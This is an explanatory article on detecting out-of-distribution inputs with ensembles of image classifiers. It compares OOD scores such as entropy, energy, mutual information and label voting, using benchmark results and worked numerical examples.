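# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs with ensembles of different neural networks

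## Out-of-distribution inputs and how their detection is measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike those a machine-learning model was trained on. Classifiers need it because they assign every input to one of a fixed list of classes, even when none of them fits. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has ten classes, including airplane, bird and truck. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, gave a network trained on CIFAR-10 a picture from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The network assigned a probability of 0.99 to one of its ten classes, compared with 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 picture, so the probability gave almost no sign that the house number was out of distribution. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in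 Neural Networks*, found that a classifier of handwritten digits assigned random noise an average confidence of 91%.

The usual safeguard is a detector that computes a number for each input, called the OOD score, and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. The score may come from one network or from several networks of the same or different designs. Whether using different designs catches more unfamiliar inputs has to be tested, and the result depends a good deal on what researchers count as unfamiliar and how they measure a detector's performance.

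### What counts as out-of-distribution

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same distribution as the network's training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one, which in detection tests usually means that it belongs to none of the trained classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a popular benchmark for detectors, defines a distribution as OOD if practically all of its probability lies where the training distribution has practically none. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, apples and mountains are OOD, and a good system has to reject them while still telling birds from trucks.

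Inputs can differ from the training data through semantic shift, where the classes are new, or covariate shift, where the classes stay the same but their appearance changes. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines semantic shift as the case where the training and test sets share no labels, and covariate shift as a change in the distribution of images $P(x)$ that leaves the relation of label to image $P(y|x)$ unchanged. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes and gives an example of each. A system trained without bicycles needs a semantic-shift detector to flag one. A system that starts operating at night encounters familiar categories, but its accuracy may suffer, and a covariate-shift detector would warn of that.

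Most OOD benchmarks test only for the first kind of warning. As Zhang and colleagues put it, a blurry dog is still a dog, and the classifier should label it as one. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), researchers more often use covariate shift to test whether a model generalises, with the set of labels unchanged. Results on ensembles therefore need to be sorted by the kind of shift tested. An ensemble that stays accurate on blurred or night-time pictures is robust to those changes, but it may still label a bicycle as a motorcycle with full confidence.

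According to *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), existing methods rely heavily on covariate shift even when they are meant to find new classes, so they easily flag known classes as OOD just because they look different. A simple probabilistic model of low-level image statistics detected covariate shift almost perfectly. A high score on a test whose OOD images also differ in style may therefore have little to do with recognizing new classes. To guard against this, Zhang and colleagues run a second version of their ImageNet tests in which corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of known classes count as ID. Every method they tried did considerably worse on that version.

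Benchmarks also sort OOD data by difficulty into near-OOD inputs, which closely resemble the training data, and far-OOD inputs, which clearly differ from it. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues put CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet in the near group because both show specific objects such as bottles and apples. They first removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images that overlapped with CIFAR. Their far group contains handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) describes the same division in terms of shift, with near-OOD data differing from the ID data only in their classes and far-OOD data differing in appearance as well.

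ImageNet-1K, a much larger photograph collection, has a thousand classes, so similarity of meaning no longer cleanly separates near from far OOD datasets. Zhang and colleagues instead grouped the datasets by how well existing detectors performed on them. "Near" on ImageNet therefore means "hard for the detectors of 2023". This definition is slightly circular, and the same datasets may not be hard for a new kind of detector.

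### Four scores from one network

A classifier's last layer produces one real number per class, the logit $f_k(x)$ for class $k$. The softmax function turns the $K$ logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Softmax uses the exponential function, which grows so fast that modest differences between logits become large differences between probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel say this is why networks seldom spread probability evenly across the classes, even when an input fits none of them.

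The simplest score is based on the **maximum softmax probability**, the baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed. The score is $1 - \max_k p_k(x)$, so a higher value suggests an OOD input. The noise example shows that the maximum probability is a poor absolute measure of confidence. However, detection depends only on how inputs are ranked, and ID inputs tend to get higher probabilities than OOD inputs.

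**Entropy** takes in the whole distribution:

$$H(x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(x) \log p_k(x)$$

The entropy of the predicted class probabilities is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely. Suppose a ten-class network gives two pictures the same top probability of 0.6, so the maximum softmax probability cannot separate them. If the first picture has the other 0.4 on a single class, its entropy is 0.67. If the second has it spread evenly over the other nine classes, its entropy is 1.55.

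The **energy score** of Liu and colleagues skips the softmax and works on the logits (their formula also has a temperature parameter, here set to 1):

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}$$

Higher energy suggests that an input is out-of-distribution. The softmax discards some of this information. Suppose a three-class network outputs the logits 9, 3 and 1 for one picture and 5, −1 and −3 for another. Each logit in the second set is 4 lower, which does not change the softmax, so both pictures get a top probability of 0.997. Their energies, however, are about −9 and −5. The house number and the CIFAR-10 picture from the opening example differ in the same way, with energies of −7.11 and −11.19. Liu and colleagues explain the gap with the identity $\log \max_k p_k(x) = E(x) + \max_k f_k(x)$. Familiar inputs tend to have lower energy and a higher top logit, so the two terms partly cancel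 and the softmax probability loses part of the signal.

The fourth score ignores the output layer. Just before the logits, a network represents each image as a long vector of numbers, its features. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale these vectors to length one and measure the **distance to the nearest training examples**:

$$r_k(x) = \lVert z(x) - z_{(k)} \rVert_2$$

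Here $z(x)$ is the scaled feature vector of the new image and $z_{(k)}$ is that of the $k$-th closest training image. Sun and colleagues used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10. Earlier distance methods assumed that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, but the features failed a statistical test of this assumption by Sun and colleagues. Their score doesn't need the assumption, but it requires storing a feature vector for every training image.

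### AUROC and FPR95

Papers most often report two measures, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input is scored as more likely to be OOD than a random ID input. Random scoring gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

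Ten made-up scores are enough to compute both:

| Inputs | Scores (higher = more suspicious) |
|---|---|
| Five ID | 0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.30, 0.60 |
| Five OOD | 0.20, 0.45, 0.70, 0.80, 0.85 |

The five ID and five OOD inputs form 25 pairs of one ID and one OOD input. The OOD score of 0.20 is higher than two of the ID scores, 0.45 is higher than four, and the other three are higher than all five. The OOD input therefore has the higher score in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 84%. FPR95 uses a threshold that accepts at least 95% of ID inputs. With only five ID inputs, the threshold has to accept all of them, so it must lie just above the highest ID score, 0.60. Two of the five OOD inputs score below this threshold, so FPR95 is 40%.

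If the single ID score of 0.60 is lowered to 0.35, AUROC rises only to 88%, while FPR95 halves to 20%. This is because FPR95 depends on the few most suspicious-looking ID inputs, whereas AUROC averages over all of them. The two metrics also diverge in real results. Using a CIFAR-10 network and six OOD datasets, Liu and colleagues replaced the softmax probability with energy, which cut the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0% but raised the average AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On the house numbers alone, FPR95 improved but AUROC got slightly worse.

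Papers disagree on which class is positive when they report FPR95. In most of this literature, "positive" means ID, so a false positive is an OOD input mistaken for ID. Liu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues follow that convention, as do Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. Zhang and colleagues reverse it. They set the threshold to detect 95% of OOD inputs and report the percentage of ID inputs wrongly flagged, which is 60% instead of 40% for the original ten scores. AUROC is the same under either convention, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, so it is safer to compare across papers.

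The choice of score alone can move a result by several points. Zhang and colleagues computed these AUROCs, in per cent, with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K, changing only the score:

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
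| Nearest-neighbour distance | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |

The nearest-neighbour distance leads in three columns and comes last in the fourth by almost five points. The labels "near" and "far" do not always predict difficulty: on CIFAR-100, the softmax probability reached 80.3% on the near group and only 77.8% on the far one. This comparison does not include entropy, but Xia and Bouganis (2022) tested it in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, using ResNet-50s trained on 200 ImageNet classes. Averaged over nine OOD datasets, a single network's FPR95 was 66.6% with the softmax probability, 62.1% with entropy and 47.7% with energy. Researchers who change the score and the architecture together could easily misattribute a gain of that size to the architecture.

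Fitting a detector on examples from the OOD datasets used to test it also inflates results. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, fitted a linear rule to the features of CIFAR-100 networks. Its AUROC was 94.5% on new images from an OOD dataset used in the fitting. When they withheld that dataset from the fitting, AUROC dropped to 74.7%, below the 80.8% of a score that required no fitting. The rule had mostly learned to recognise particular datasets. Tuning a single constant on a separate validation dataset did not inflate results in this way. An ensemble that learns from OOD examples how to weight its members could have the same problem, which only a test on datasets left out of the fitting can rule out.

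### Network designs and ensembles

Five families of image network recur in this work. A plain convolutional network slides small learned filters over the image. Each layer filters the previous layer's output, so later layers respond to larger and more complex patterns. A ResNet is a convolutional network with shortcuts that add each block's input to its output, so the block only has to learn a correction. This makes very deep networks trainable. In a DenseNet, each layer within a block receives the concatenated outputs of all earlier layers in that block. An Inception model applies filters of several sizes to the same input in parallel and joins the results, which combines fine and coarse detail at each stage. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each into a vector and repeatedly mixes information among all the patches, so distant parts of the image can influence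 each other starting in the first layer.

When used as classifiers, all five end in a feature vector and a set of logits, so the four scores apply to any of them.

A deep ensemble consists of several separately trained networks, its members, whose outputs a detector combines. The standard kind is a same-architecture ensemble, whose members share one design and one training set and differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Xia and Bouganis trained five ResNet-50s with the random seeds 1 to 5 and averaged the members' class probabilities. The members' disagreement, measured as mutual information, can also serve as a score.

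A mixed-architecture ensemble has members of different designs, such as a ResNet, a DenseNet and a vision transformer. Its natural control is a same-architecture ensemble with the same number of members, the same training data and the same score, since random starting weights alone make networks err on different images. A single larger network is a second useful control, because it may do as well with the same computation. Many ensembles that mix architectures also vary other things. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, for example, combined an ordinary classifier with two based on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. The members differ in architecture, training objective and training data, so the results do not show how much architecture contributed.

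## Turning several networks' outputs into one warning score

An ensemble of five networks produces five sets of class probabilities for each picture, but a detector needs one number to compare with its threshold. It can average the members' probabilities and score the average, or it can score each member's output and average the scores. It can also measure only how far the members' predictions differ, regardless of how confident they are. When Xia and Bouganis applied several such scores to the same five networks, the average FPR95 ranged from 43.4% to 78.8% depending on the score.

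### Splitting an ensemble's entropy

Let $p_{m,k}$ be the probability that member $m$ gives to class $k$, and let $\bar p_k$ be the mean of that probability over all $M$ members. **Ensemble entropy** is the entropy of the averaged probabilities, $H(\bar p)$. **Average entropy** is the mean of the members' own entropies. Subtracting average entropy from ensemble entropy gives the **mutual information**:

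$$\text{MI} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

This difference measures disagreement, which a short derivation makes clear. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The members' average divergence from their mean is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sum_{k} p_{m,k}\log\frac{p_{m,k}}{\bar p_k} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sum_{k} p_{m,k}\log p_{m,k} \;-\; \sum_{k}\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p_{m,k}\Big)\log \bar p_k$$

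The double sum on the right is the average entropy with a minus sign. The expression in brackets is just $\bar p_k$, so the rest of the right-hand side is the ensemble entropy. The average divergence therefore equals the mutual information, and

$$\text{ensemble entropy} = \text{average entropy} + \text{mutual information}$$

Because a KL divergence is never negative, ensemble entropy is never lower than average entropy.

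Two members and two classes are enough to show how the three scores differ. The values below use natural logarithms.

| Members' probabilities | Ensemble entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident disagreement: (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| Shared doubt: (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Confident agreement: (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.1) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

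Ensemble entropy has the same value when members confidently disagree as when they are all unsure. This does a detector little harm, since both are reasons for suspicion. Average entropy misses disagreement between two confident members. Mutual information has a more awkward gap because it is zero both when neither member can tell the classes apart and when both are confident and agree. A detector that uses only mutual information therefore accepts pictures that neither member can classify.

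Averaging the members' maximum softmax probabilities has the same weakness as averaging their entropies. If two members each give their top class a probability of 0.9, the average is 0.9 whether or not they chose the same class. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues consistently got their worst results from this average.

Mutual information also has a narrower range than entropy. The mean $\bar p_k$ is at least $p_{m,k}/M$, so the ratio inside the logarithm is at most $M$ and mutual information is at most $\log M$. For five members, this limit is 1.61 regardless of the number of classes, while ensemble entropy over 200 classes can reach 5.30.

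The energy score works on logits, so this decomposition does not apply to it. The detector can compute the energy $E_m(x)$ of each member and take the mean:

$$\bar E(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} E_m(x)$$

Taking a plain mean of the networks' energy scores assumes they are comparable, which is less safe when the networks have different designs and their scores differ in scale.

### Why members might disagree on unfamiliar inputs

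Disagreement among the networks can serve as a warning score for inputs unlike the training data. Near the training examples, the networks give similar answers because they all have to fit the same data. Further away, the data constrain them less, and their random starting weights can lead them to different answers.

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, illustrated this with a one-dimensional regression problem. They drew 20 training points from the curve $y = x^3$ with added noise and trained five networks, each of which output a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$. The variance of the combined prediction is

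$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2 + \Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mu_m^2 - \mu_*^2\Big)$$

where $\mu_*$ is the average of the means. This splits in the same way as the entropy. The members' own uncertainty comes first, and the bracket holds the spread of their predictions. Combining the networks improved the uncertainty estimates most in regions far from the training points.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also set the usual recipe for a deep ensemble, in which every member trains on the full dataset, and recommended five members as a default. They tried giving each member a random resample of the training data instead, but this made performance worse. Such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks usually benefit from more data.

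"Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles" measured uncertainty in its image experiments by the entropy of the ensemble's prediction. In one experiment, networks trained on handwritten digits classified letters from the NotMNIST collection. Adding networks to the ensemble raised the entropy on letters, while the entropy on digits stayed low. The entropy on letters rose much faster than with MC-dropout, which gets several predictions from one network by randomly switching off some of its units. Uncertainty was also higher on unseen classes in two further tests, one with networks trained on house numbers and shown CIFAR-10 pictures, the other with networks trained on ImageNet dogs and shown other ImageNet images.

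Ensemble entropy includes each member's own uncertainty, so these experiments do not show how much disagreement contributed. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues defined a disagreement measure, the sum of the members' KL divergences from the mean, which is $M$ times the mutual information, but they used it only to select examples to look at. Agreement was highest on the letter I, which looks like the digit 1, and disagreement was higher on letters that looked unlike any digit. This is intuitive, but it also suggests that disagreement may be weakest on near-OOD inputs.

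Members can also agree by chance. Jain, Liu and colleagues point out in *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles* (2020) that five networks may happen to make similar predictions far from any training point, so the ensemble appears confident, which they call "uncertainty collapse". To counter this, they add a training term that rewards members for making different predictions on inputs drawn at random from the whole input space. They worked on regression and wanted better predictions and uncertainty estimates rather than an OOD detector, but a small ensemble of classifiers can also agree by chance.

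Many papers frame the argument by distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more training examples do not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. Average entropy is usually taken to estimate the aleatoric part, and mutual information the epistemic part. Because the model lacks knowledge about OOD inputs, mutual information looks like the natural score for detecting them.

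*Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) uses the mutual information of five networks as its main score for deciding when to withhold automated triage. The gap in the table above can affect this decision. If all five networks give benign and malignant a probability of 50% each, mutual information is zero, so a rule based on it alone would still triage the image automatically.

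### Five ResNet-50s against nine OOD datasets

Xia and Bouganis tested the intuition directly on photographs. Their five ResNet-50s, trained on 200 ImageNet classes, had an average classification error of 19.0%. Averaging their probabilities reduced it to 16.3%. The nine OOD datasets covered a wide range of difficulty:

- Near-ImageNet-200 contains ImageNet classes similar in meaning to the training classes.
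- Caltech-45, Openimage-O and iNaturalist contain photographs of other objects, plants and animals.
- Textures contains surface patterns.
- Colorectal and Colonoscopy contain microscope images of tissue and frames from medical videos.
- Noise contains computer-generated random pixels.
- ImageNet-O contains images on which a trained ResNet is confidently wrong.

The table gives means over the nine datasets, in per cent. Each single-network figure is also a mean over the five members.

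| Score | Networks | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | one | 84.5 | 66.6 |
| Entropy | one | 86.0 | 62.1 |
| Energy | one | 88.6 | 47.7 |
| Maximum of the averaged probabilities | five | 86.7 | 63.5 |
| Ensemble entropy | five | 88.2 | 58.0 |
| Average entropy | five | 88.1 | 57.5 |
| Mutual information | five | 83.5 | 78.8 |
| Average energy | five | 90.2 | 43.4 |

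Mutual information performed worse than the softmax probability of a single network. On iNaturalist, its FPR95 was 90.1%, compared with 59.2% for a single network's entropy. Average entropy, which ignores disagreement between the networks, did about as well as ensemble entropy.

The energy of one network had an FPR95 ten points lower than the entropy of all five, with a fifth of the computation. Switching from entropy to energy lowered FPR95 by about 14 points, whether there was one network or five. Increasing the number of networks from one to five lowered it by about 4 points with either score. In this experiment, the choice of score mattered more than the number of networks, and the gains from changing each were roughly additive.

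The average makes the advantage of energy look more general than it was. More than half of the ten-point gap between one network's energy and five networks' entropy came from the microscope images and the random noise, which few users would expect to be hard to detect. On the other seven datasets, the gap was about 5.5 points. The average AUROCs were closer, at 88.6% and 88.2%, and the five-network entropy scored higher on four of the nine datasets.

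Near-ImageNet-200 was one of those four. A single network's energy had an AUROC of 76.0%, compared with 78.2% for its entropy. The average energy of five networks reached 77.6%, still below the single network's entropy, while ensemble entropy reached 79.7%. The FPR95 of every score was between 80% and 85%, meaning that each wrongly accepted at least 80% of the OOD images. Replacing entropy with energy therefore didn't improve detection of near-OOD inputs, and neither the better score nor the extra networks came close to solving the problem.

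Mutual information outperformed the other scores only on ImageNet-O. That dataset's images were selected to make a ResNet confidently wrong, which puts entropy-based scores at a disadvantage.

### Why disagreement failed

Xia and Bouganis argue that mutual information did poorly for the same reason that average entropy did well, which is that each member was already uncertain on most OOD images. Mutual information is high only when members confidently contradict each other, and they seldom do so when each spreads its probability over many classes. In the two-class example, shared uncertainty forces mutual information down to zero. With 200 classes, uncertainty limits mutual information less, because members can be uncertain about different classes, but the OOD images with high average entropy still had fairly low mutual information.

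Mutual information, which measures disagreement between the networks, varied much less from image to image than average entropy did. Ensemble entropy is the sum of the two, so it mostly followed average entropy. Adding mutual information to average entropy helped on Textures, but on iNaturalist it raised FPR95 from 52.3% to 57.2%. Among images with equal average entropy, ID and OOD images had similar amounts of disagreement. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) reports the same pattern.

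Xia and Bouganis suggest that ImageNet-O is an exception for the same reason. Members are confident on those images, so their average entropy is low, which allows more disagreement between them. If this is right, mutual information is most useful for detecting inputs that produce confident errors and least useful where members are uncertain.

### Members as separate detectors

If disagreement is a poor signal, the better performance of ensembles needs another explanation. Xia and Bouganis propose treating each member as a separate OOD detector. One member may give a low score to a strange picture that another member scores highly. Averaging the scores helps when members make detection errors on different pictures, which is different from disagreeing about a picture's class.

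They support this with Jensen's inequality. Take any OOD score $U_m(x)$ from member $m$, and convert it to a probability with two constants that all members share:

$$P_m(\text{OOD}\mid x) = a\,U_m(x) + b$$

Since the conversion is linear, averaging the scores is the same as averaging these probabilities. Let $s$ be the true status of the picture, ID or OOD. The function $-\log$ is convex, so

$$-\log\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} P_m(s\mid x)\Big) \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\big(-\log P_m(s\mid x)\big)$$

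The left side is the log loss of the combined detector, a penalty that grows as the probability given to the correct answer shrinks. The right side is the mean of the members' log losses. Suppose two members give an OOD picture probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 of being OOD. Their losses are 0.105 and 1.204, with a mean of 0.655. The averaged probability is 0.6, and its loss is 0.511, which is lower than the mean loss but much higher than the first member's. The inequality does not guarantee that the combined detector will beat its best member, so someone who could identify that member in advance might do better by using it alone.

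The inequality also concerns log loss, while AUROC and FPR95 depend on how the detector ranks pictures. Log loss can fall while the ranking gets worse. Here is a made-up case with three members and two pictures:

| Probability of being OOD | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID picture | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| OOD picture | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

Members 1 and 2 rank the two pictures correctly, but member 3 is wrong by such a wide margin that the average ranks them in the wrong order. The averaged detector's log loss over the two pictures is still lower than the members' mean log loss (0.82 versus 0.89), consistent with Jensen's inequality.

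On the experiment's random-noise images, replacing one network's entropy with ensemble entropy raised AUROC from 83.6% to 87.0%, but FPR95 got slightly worse, rising from 64.8% to 65.8%. The inequality applies to averaged scores, not to ensemble entropy, which is computed from averaged probabilities. For both methods, only a measurement can show whether FPR95 improves.

The argument also doesn't establish how large the gain is. If all members give the same probability, the two sides are equal and the ensemble adds nothing. The gain in log loss grows as the members' scores spread apart, but spread alone does not make a detector good, as member 3 shows. Different architectures could help if they make members fail on different pictures without making each member much worse. This experiment could not test that because all five networks were ResNet-50s.

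### Disagreement scores in 2025 and 2026

Mutual information has performed better in later studies, but it was not clearly the best score in any of them. Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, fine-tuned four vision transformers of one design on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as OOD data. Mutual information had a higher AUROC than ensemble entropy (82.5% against 81.9%), but entropy had a better (lower) FPR95 (56.7% against 57.0%). These figures come from a single run, so such small differences could easily be chance.

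Turkoglu and colleagues nevertheless describe mutual information as the more informative score for OOD detection. With their own method, which gives each member a different rescaling of the same pretrained weights, entropy does slightly better, with an AUROC of 83.9% against 82.7% for mutual information. This gap is much smaller than the ones on photographs of unrelated objects. CIFAR-10 is a near-OOD dataset for a CIFAR-100 network, and the gap was also fairly small on Near-ImageNet-200, where ensemble entropy reached 79.7% and mutual information 77.9%. Mutual information may lose less on near-OOD inputs because the members' individual predictions are more confident there, but neither study tests this explanation.

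*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compared three measures of disagreement between ensemble members, using CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data. Mutual information did best. A measure that is zero whenever the members choose the same top class gave a weaker signal because it ignores differences in confidence. According to the paper, the ranking may depend on the kind of shift and the test. Outperforming other disagreement measures also does not show that mutual information is better than ensemble entropy.

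Ambiguous training data provide the best argument for mutual information. *Logit Disagreement* (Raina, 2025) discusses DirtyMNIST, in which half the images are ordinary handwritten digits and half are digits that a person might read as more than one number. Networks are rightly uncertain about the ambiguous half, so their entropy is high on many ID images and cannot cleanly separate them from pictures of clothing. Mutual information stays low when all members are uncertain in the same way, which is a fault on unfamiliar pictures but here lets the detector correctly accept an ambiguous digit.

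Raina also acknowledges that mutual information has done worse than entropy in earlier tests, and suggests that poorly calibrated softmax probabilities may be to blame. The proposed alternative measures disagreement in the logits of the predicted class. It divides each member's logit $z_m$ by the sum over all members to get a weight $\eta_m$, then computes

$$D(x) = \frac{1}{\sum_m \eta_m^2}$$

Lower values of $D$ mean more disagreement. Two members with logits of 10 and 10 have weights of 0.5 each, so $D$ is 2. If the logits are 12 and 3, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and $D$ falls to 1.47. Raina tested this score and two related ones on Bayesian neural networks, which learn a distribution over their parameters, so each of 500 random draws from that distribution acts as a member. The new scores beat mutual information in several tests and matched it in the others. As before, using the logits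 improved the disagreement score, but on MNIST and CIFAR-10 only enough to roughly match entropy.

Other researchers have tried to make the members disagree more. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) does this for satellite images, using several output layers, or heads, on each of three shared networks. Training the heads to disagree on inputs unlike the training data consistently raised the AUROC of mutual information across four OOD datasets, by 2.1 to 2.7 points with a transformer and by 0.4 to 1.3 points with a ResNet.

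In *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, Gillis, Spadon and colleagues (2026) show how much the underlying network can matter. They put 32 heads on one network trained on five CIFAR-10 classes and used the heads' mutual information as the warning score. The other five classes served as near-OOD data and house numbers as far-OOD data. Moving from a small convolutional network to a more accurate wide ResNet raised AUROC from 64.6% to 74.6% on near-OOD data and from 69.7% to 84.5% on far-OOD data. Pushing the heads' weights apart on the small network raised their measured diversity from 0.04 to 0.98, on a scale where 1 means unrelated weights, but AUROC rose by only one point on near-OOD data and fell by about one on far-OOD data.

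Heads with different weights can still make the same predictions, so Gillis and colleagues also trained the heads to have uncorrelated activations. Compared with separating the weights alone, this raised far-OOD AUROC from 89.2% to 91.2% on a ResNet-18 and from 92.2% to 94.6% on a larger wide ResNet. Near-OOD detection improved by 1.5 points on the ResNet-18 and hardly at all on the larger network. More varied predictions can therefore improve a disagreement score, but the quality of the shared features mattered more in these tests.

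None of these experiments combines several architectures in one ensemble, but they suggest that the contrast in disagreement between ID and OOD images is a better guide than the total amount of disagreement. In the CIFAR-100 test by Turkoglu and colleagues, the separately trained transformers had an average mutual information of 0.110 on ID images and 0.354 on OOD images, while the members that shared rescaled weights had only 0.007 and 0.026. Disagreement in the second ensemble was about fourteen times lower on the OOD images, yet its AUROC was almost the same, at 82.7% compared with 82.5%. In both ensembles, disagreement was three to four times higher on OOD images than on ID images.

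Members can also disagree more because they are less accurate. When Turkoglu and colleagues started their members from larger random changes to the pretrained weights, mutual information on a flower dataset rose from 0.039 to 0.106, but accuracy fell from 94.8% to 76.3%. Similarly, one weak design in a mixed-architecture ensemble could raise mutual information on both familiar and unfamiliar pictures without making the ensemble better at telling them apart.

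## Raising the alarm when networks disagree on the label

An even simpler detector runs several networks on the same input and flags it if too few of their top labels match, without using the probabilities. All such checks assume that the members of an ensemble will disagree on the class of an OOD sample. *Intra-operative Brain Tumor Detection with Deep Learning-Optimized Hyperspectral Imaging* (2023) relies on this assumption.

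Let $\hat y_m(x)$ be the top label of member $m$. The agreement on an input is the largest share of the $M$ members that choose the same label:

$$A(x) = \max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\hat y_m(x) = k]$$

Under the unanimity rule, the detector accepts an input only if $A(x) = 1$. Under the majority rule, it accepts one if more than half of the members agree. *Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2019) also describes plurality voting, which returns the most common label however few votes it has. Plurality voting almost always produces a label, so it can reject inputs only if the winning label must also reach a minimum number of votes.

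With three networks, agreement can only be 1, 2/3 or 1/3. The designer can therefore require either unanimity or a majority, but cannot set the threshold to accept exactly 95% of ID inputs, which FPR95 requires.

### Three networks and ten classes

Suppose three networks sort pictures into ten classes, and each gives an OOD picture a random label, independently of the others. The second network matches the first with probability 1/10, and so does the third, so all three agree 1% of the time. In general, $M$ such networks with $K$ classes agree with probability $K^{-(M-1)}$.

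Suppose also that each network is right on 95% of ID pictures, again independently. All three are then right on only $0.95^3 = 85.7\%$ of them. They will rarely all make the same mistake on the rest, so requiring unanimity flags about 14% of ID pictures.

| Rule | OOD inputs accepted | ID inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 1% | 14.3% |
| Majority | 28% | 0.6% |

The majority rule nearly eliminates false alarms but lets through more than a quarter of the OOD pictures. With 100 classes instead of ten, it would let through 3%, because random labels match less often. Under unanimity, one mistaken network is enough to cause a false alarm, so false alarms become more common with each added network. Five networks would flag 23% of good inputs and ten would flag 40%.

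These false-alarm rates are too high for real networks, which tend to make mistakes on the same pictures. *Distributional Generalization* (2020) proposes that two networks trained on separate samples of the same data agree about as often as each is right, and reports this pattern on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Two networks with 95% accuracy would then agree on about 95% of ID pictures, compared with about 90% if their errors were independent. If every pair among three networks agrees on 95% of ID pictures, requiring unanimity flags between 5% and 7.5% of them, because each flagged picture has two or three disagreeing pairs.

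### When every network picks the same look-alike

Networks also tend to agree on unfamiliar pictures. CIFAR-10 has dogs but no wolves, so a network trained on it will probably call a wolf a dog. Suppose each of three networks independently does so with probability 0.8. The unanimity rule then misses 51% of the wolves, because all three networks say "dog", and the majority rule misses 90%, because at least two do.

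With five networks, requiring all of them to agree on the label misses 33% of out-of-distribution inputs, while requiring only a majority misses 94%. But the unanimity rule raises more false alarms. More votes make the majority answer more consistent, even when it is wrong. If every network always labels a particular wolf as a dog, no voting rule will flag it.

*Let's Agree to Agree* (Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall, 2019) measured this kind of agreement among 27 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. The networks classified random pixels, synthetic images from a generator trained on ImageNet, photographs of indoor scenes and the ImageNet test set. Agreement was always higher than chance, and it rose as the images became more natural and more like the training data. A label vote is therefore likely to be worst at detecting near-OOD inputs, as the digit networks' agreement on the letter "I" also suggested.

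Using different architectures may not reduce this overlap much. Hacohen and colleagues found that networks of different designs learn the same images first, and stronger ones then learn more. *When Deep Classifiers Agree* (2021) divides the number of images that every network gets right by the number that at least one gets right. This ratio was similar whether or not the networks shared an architecture. But both findings concern correct answers on ID images, so they don't settle whether a ResNet and a transformer would choose the same wrong label for a wolf.

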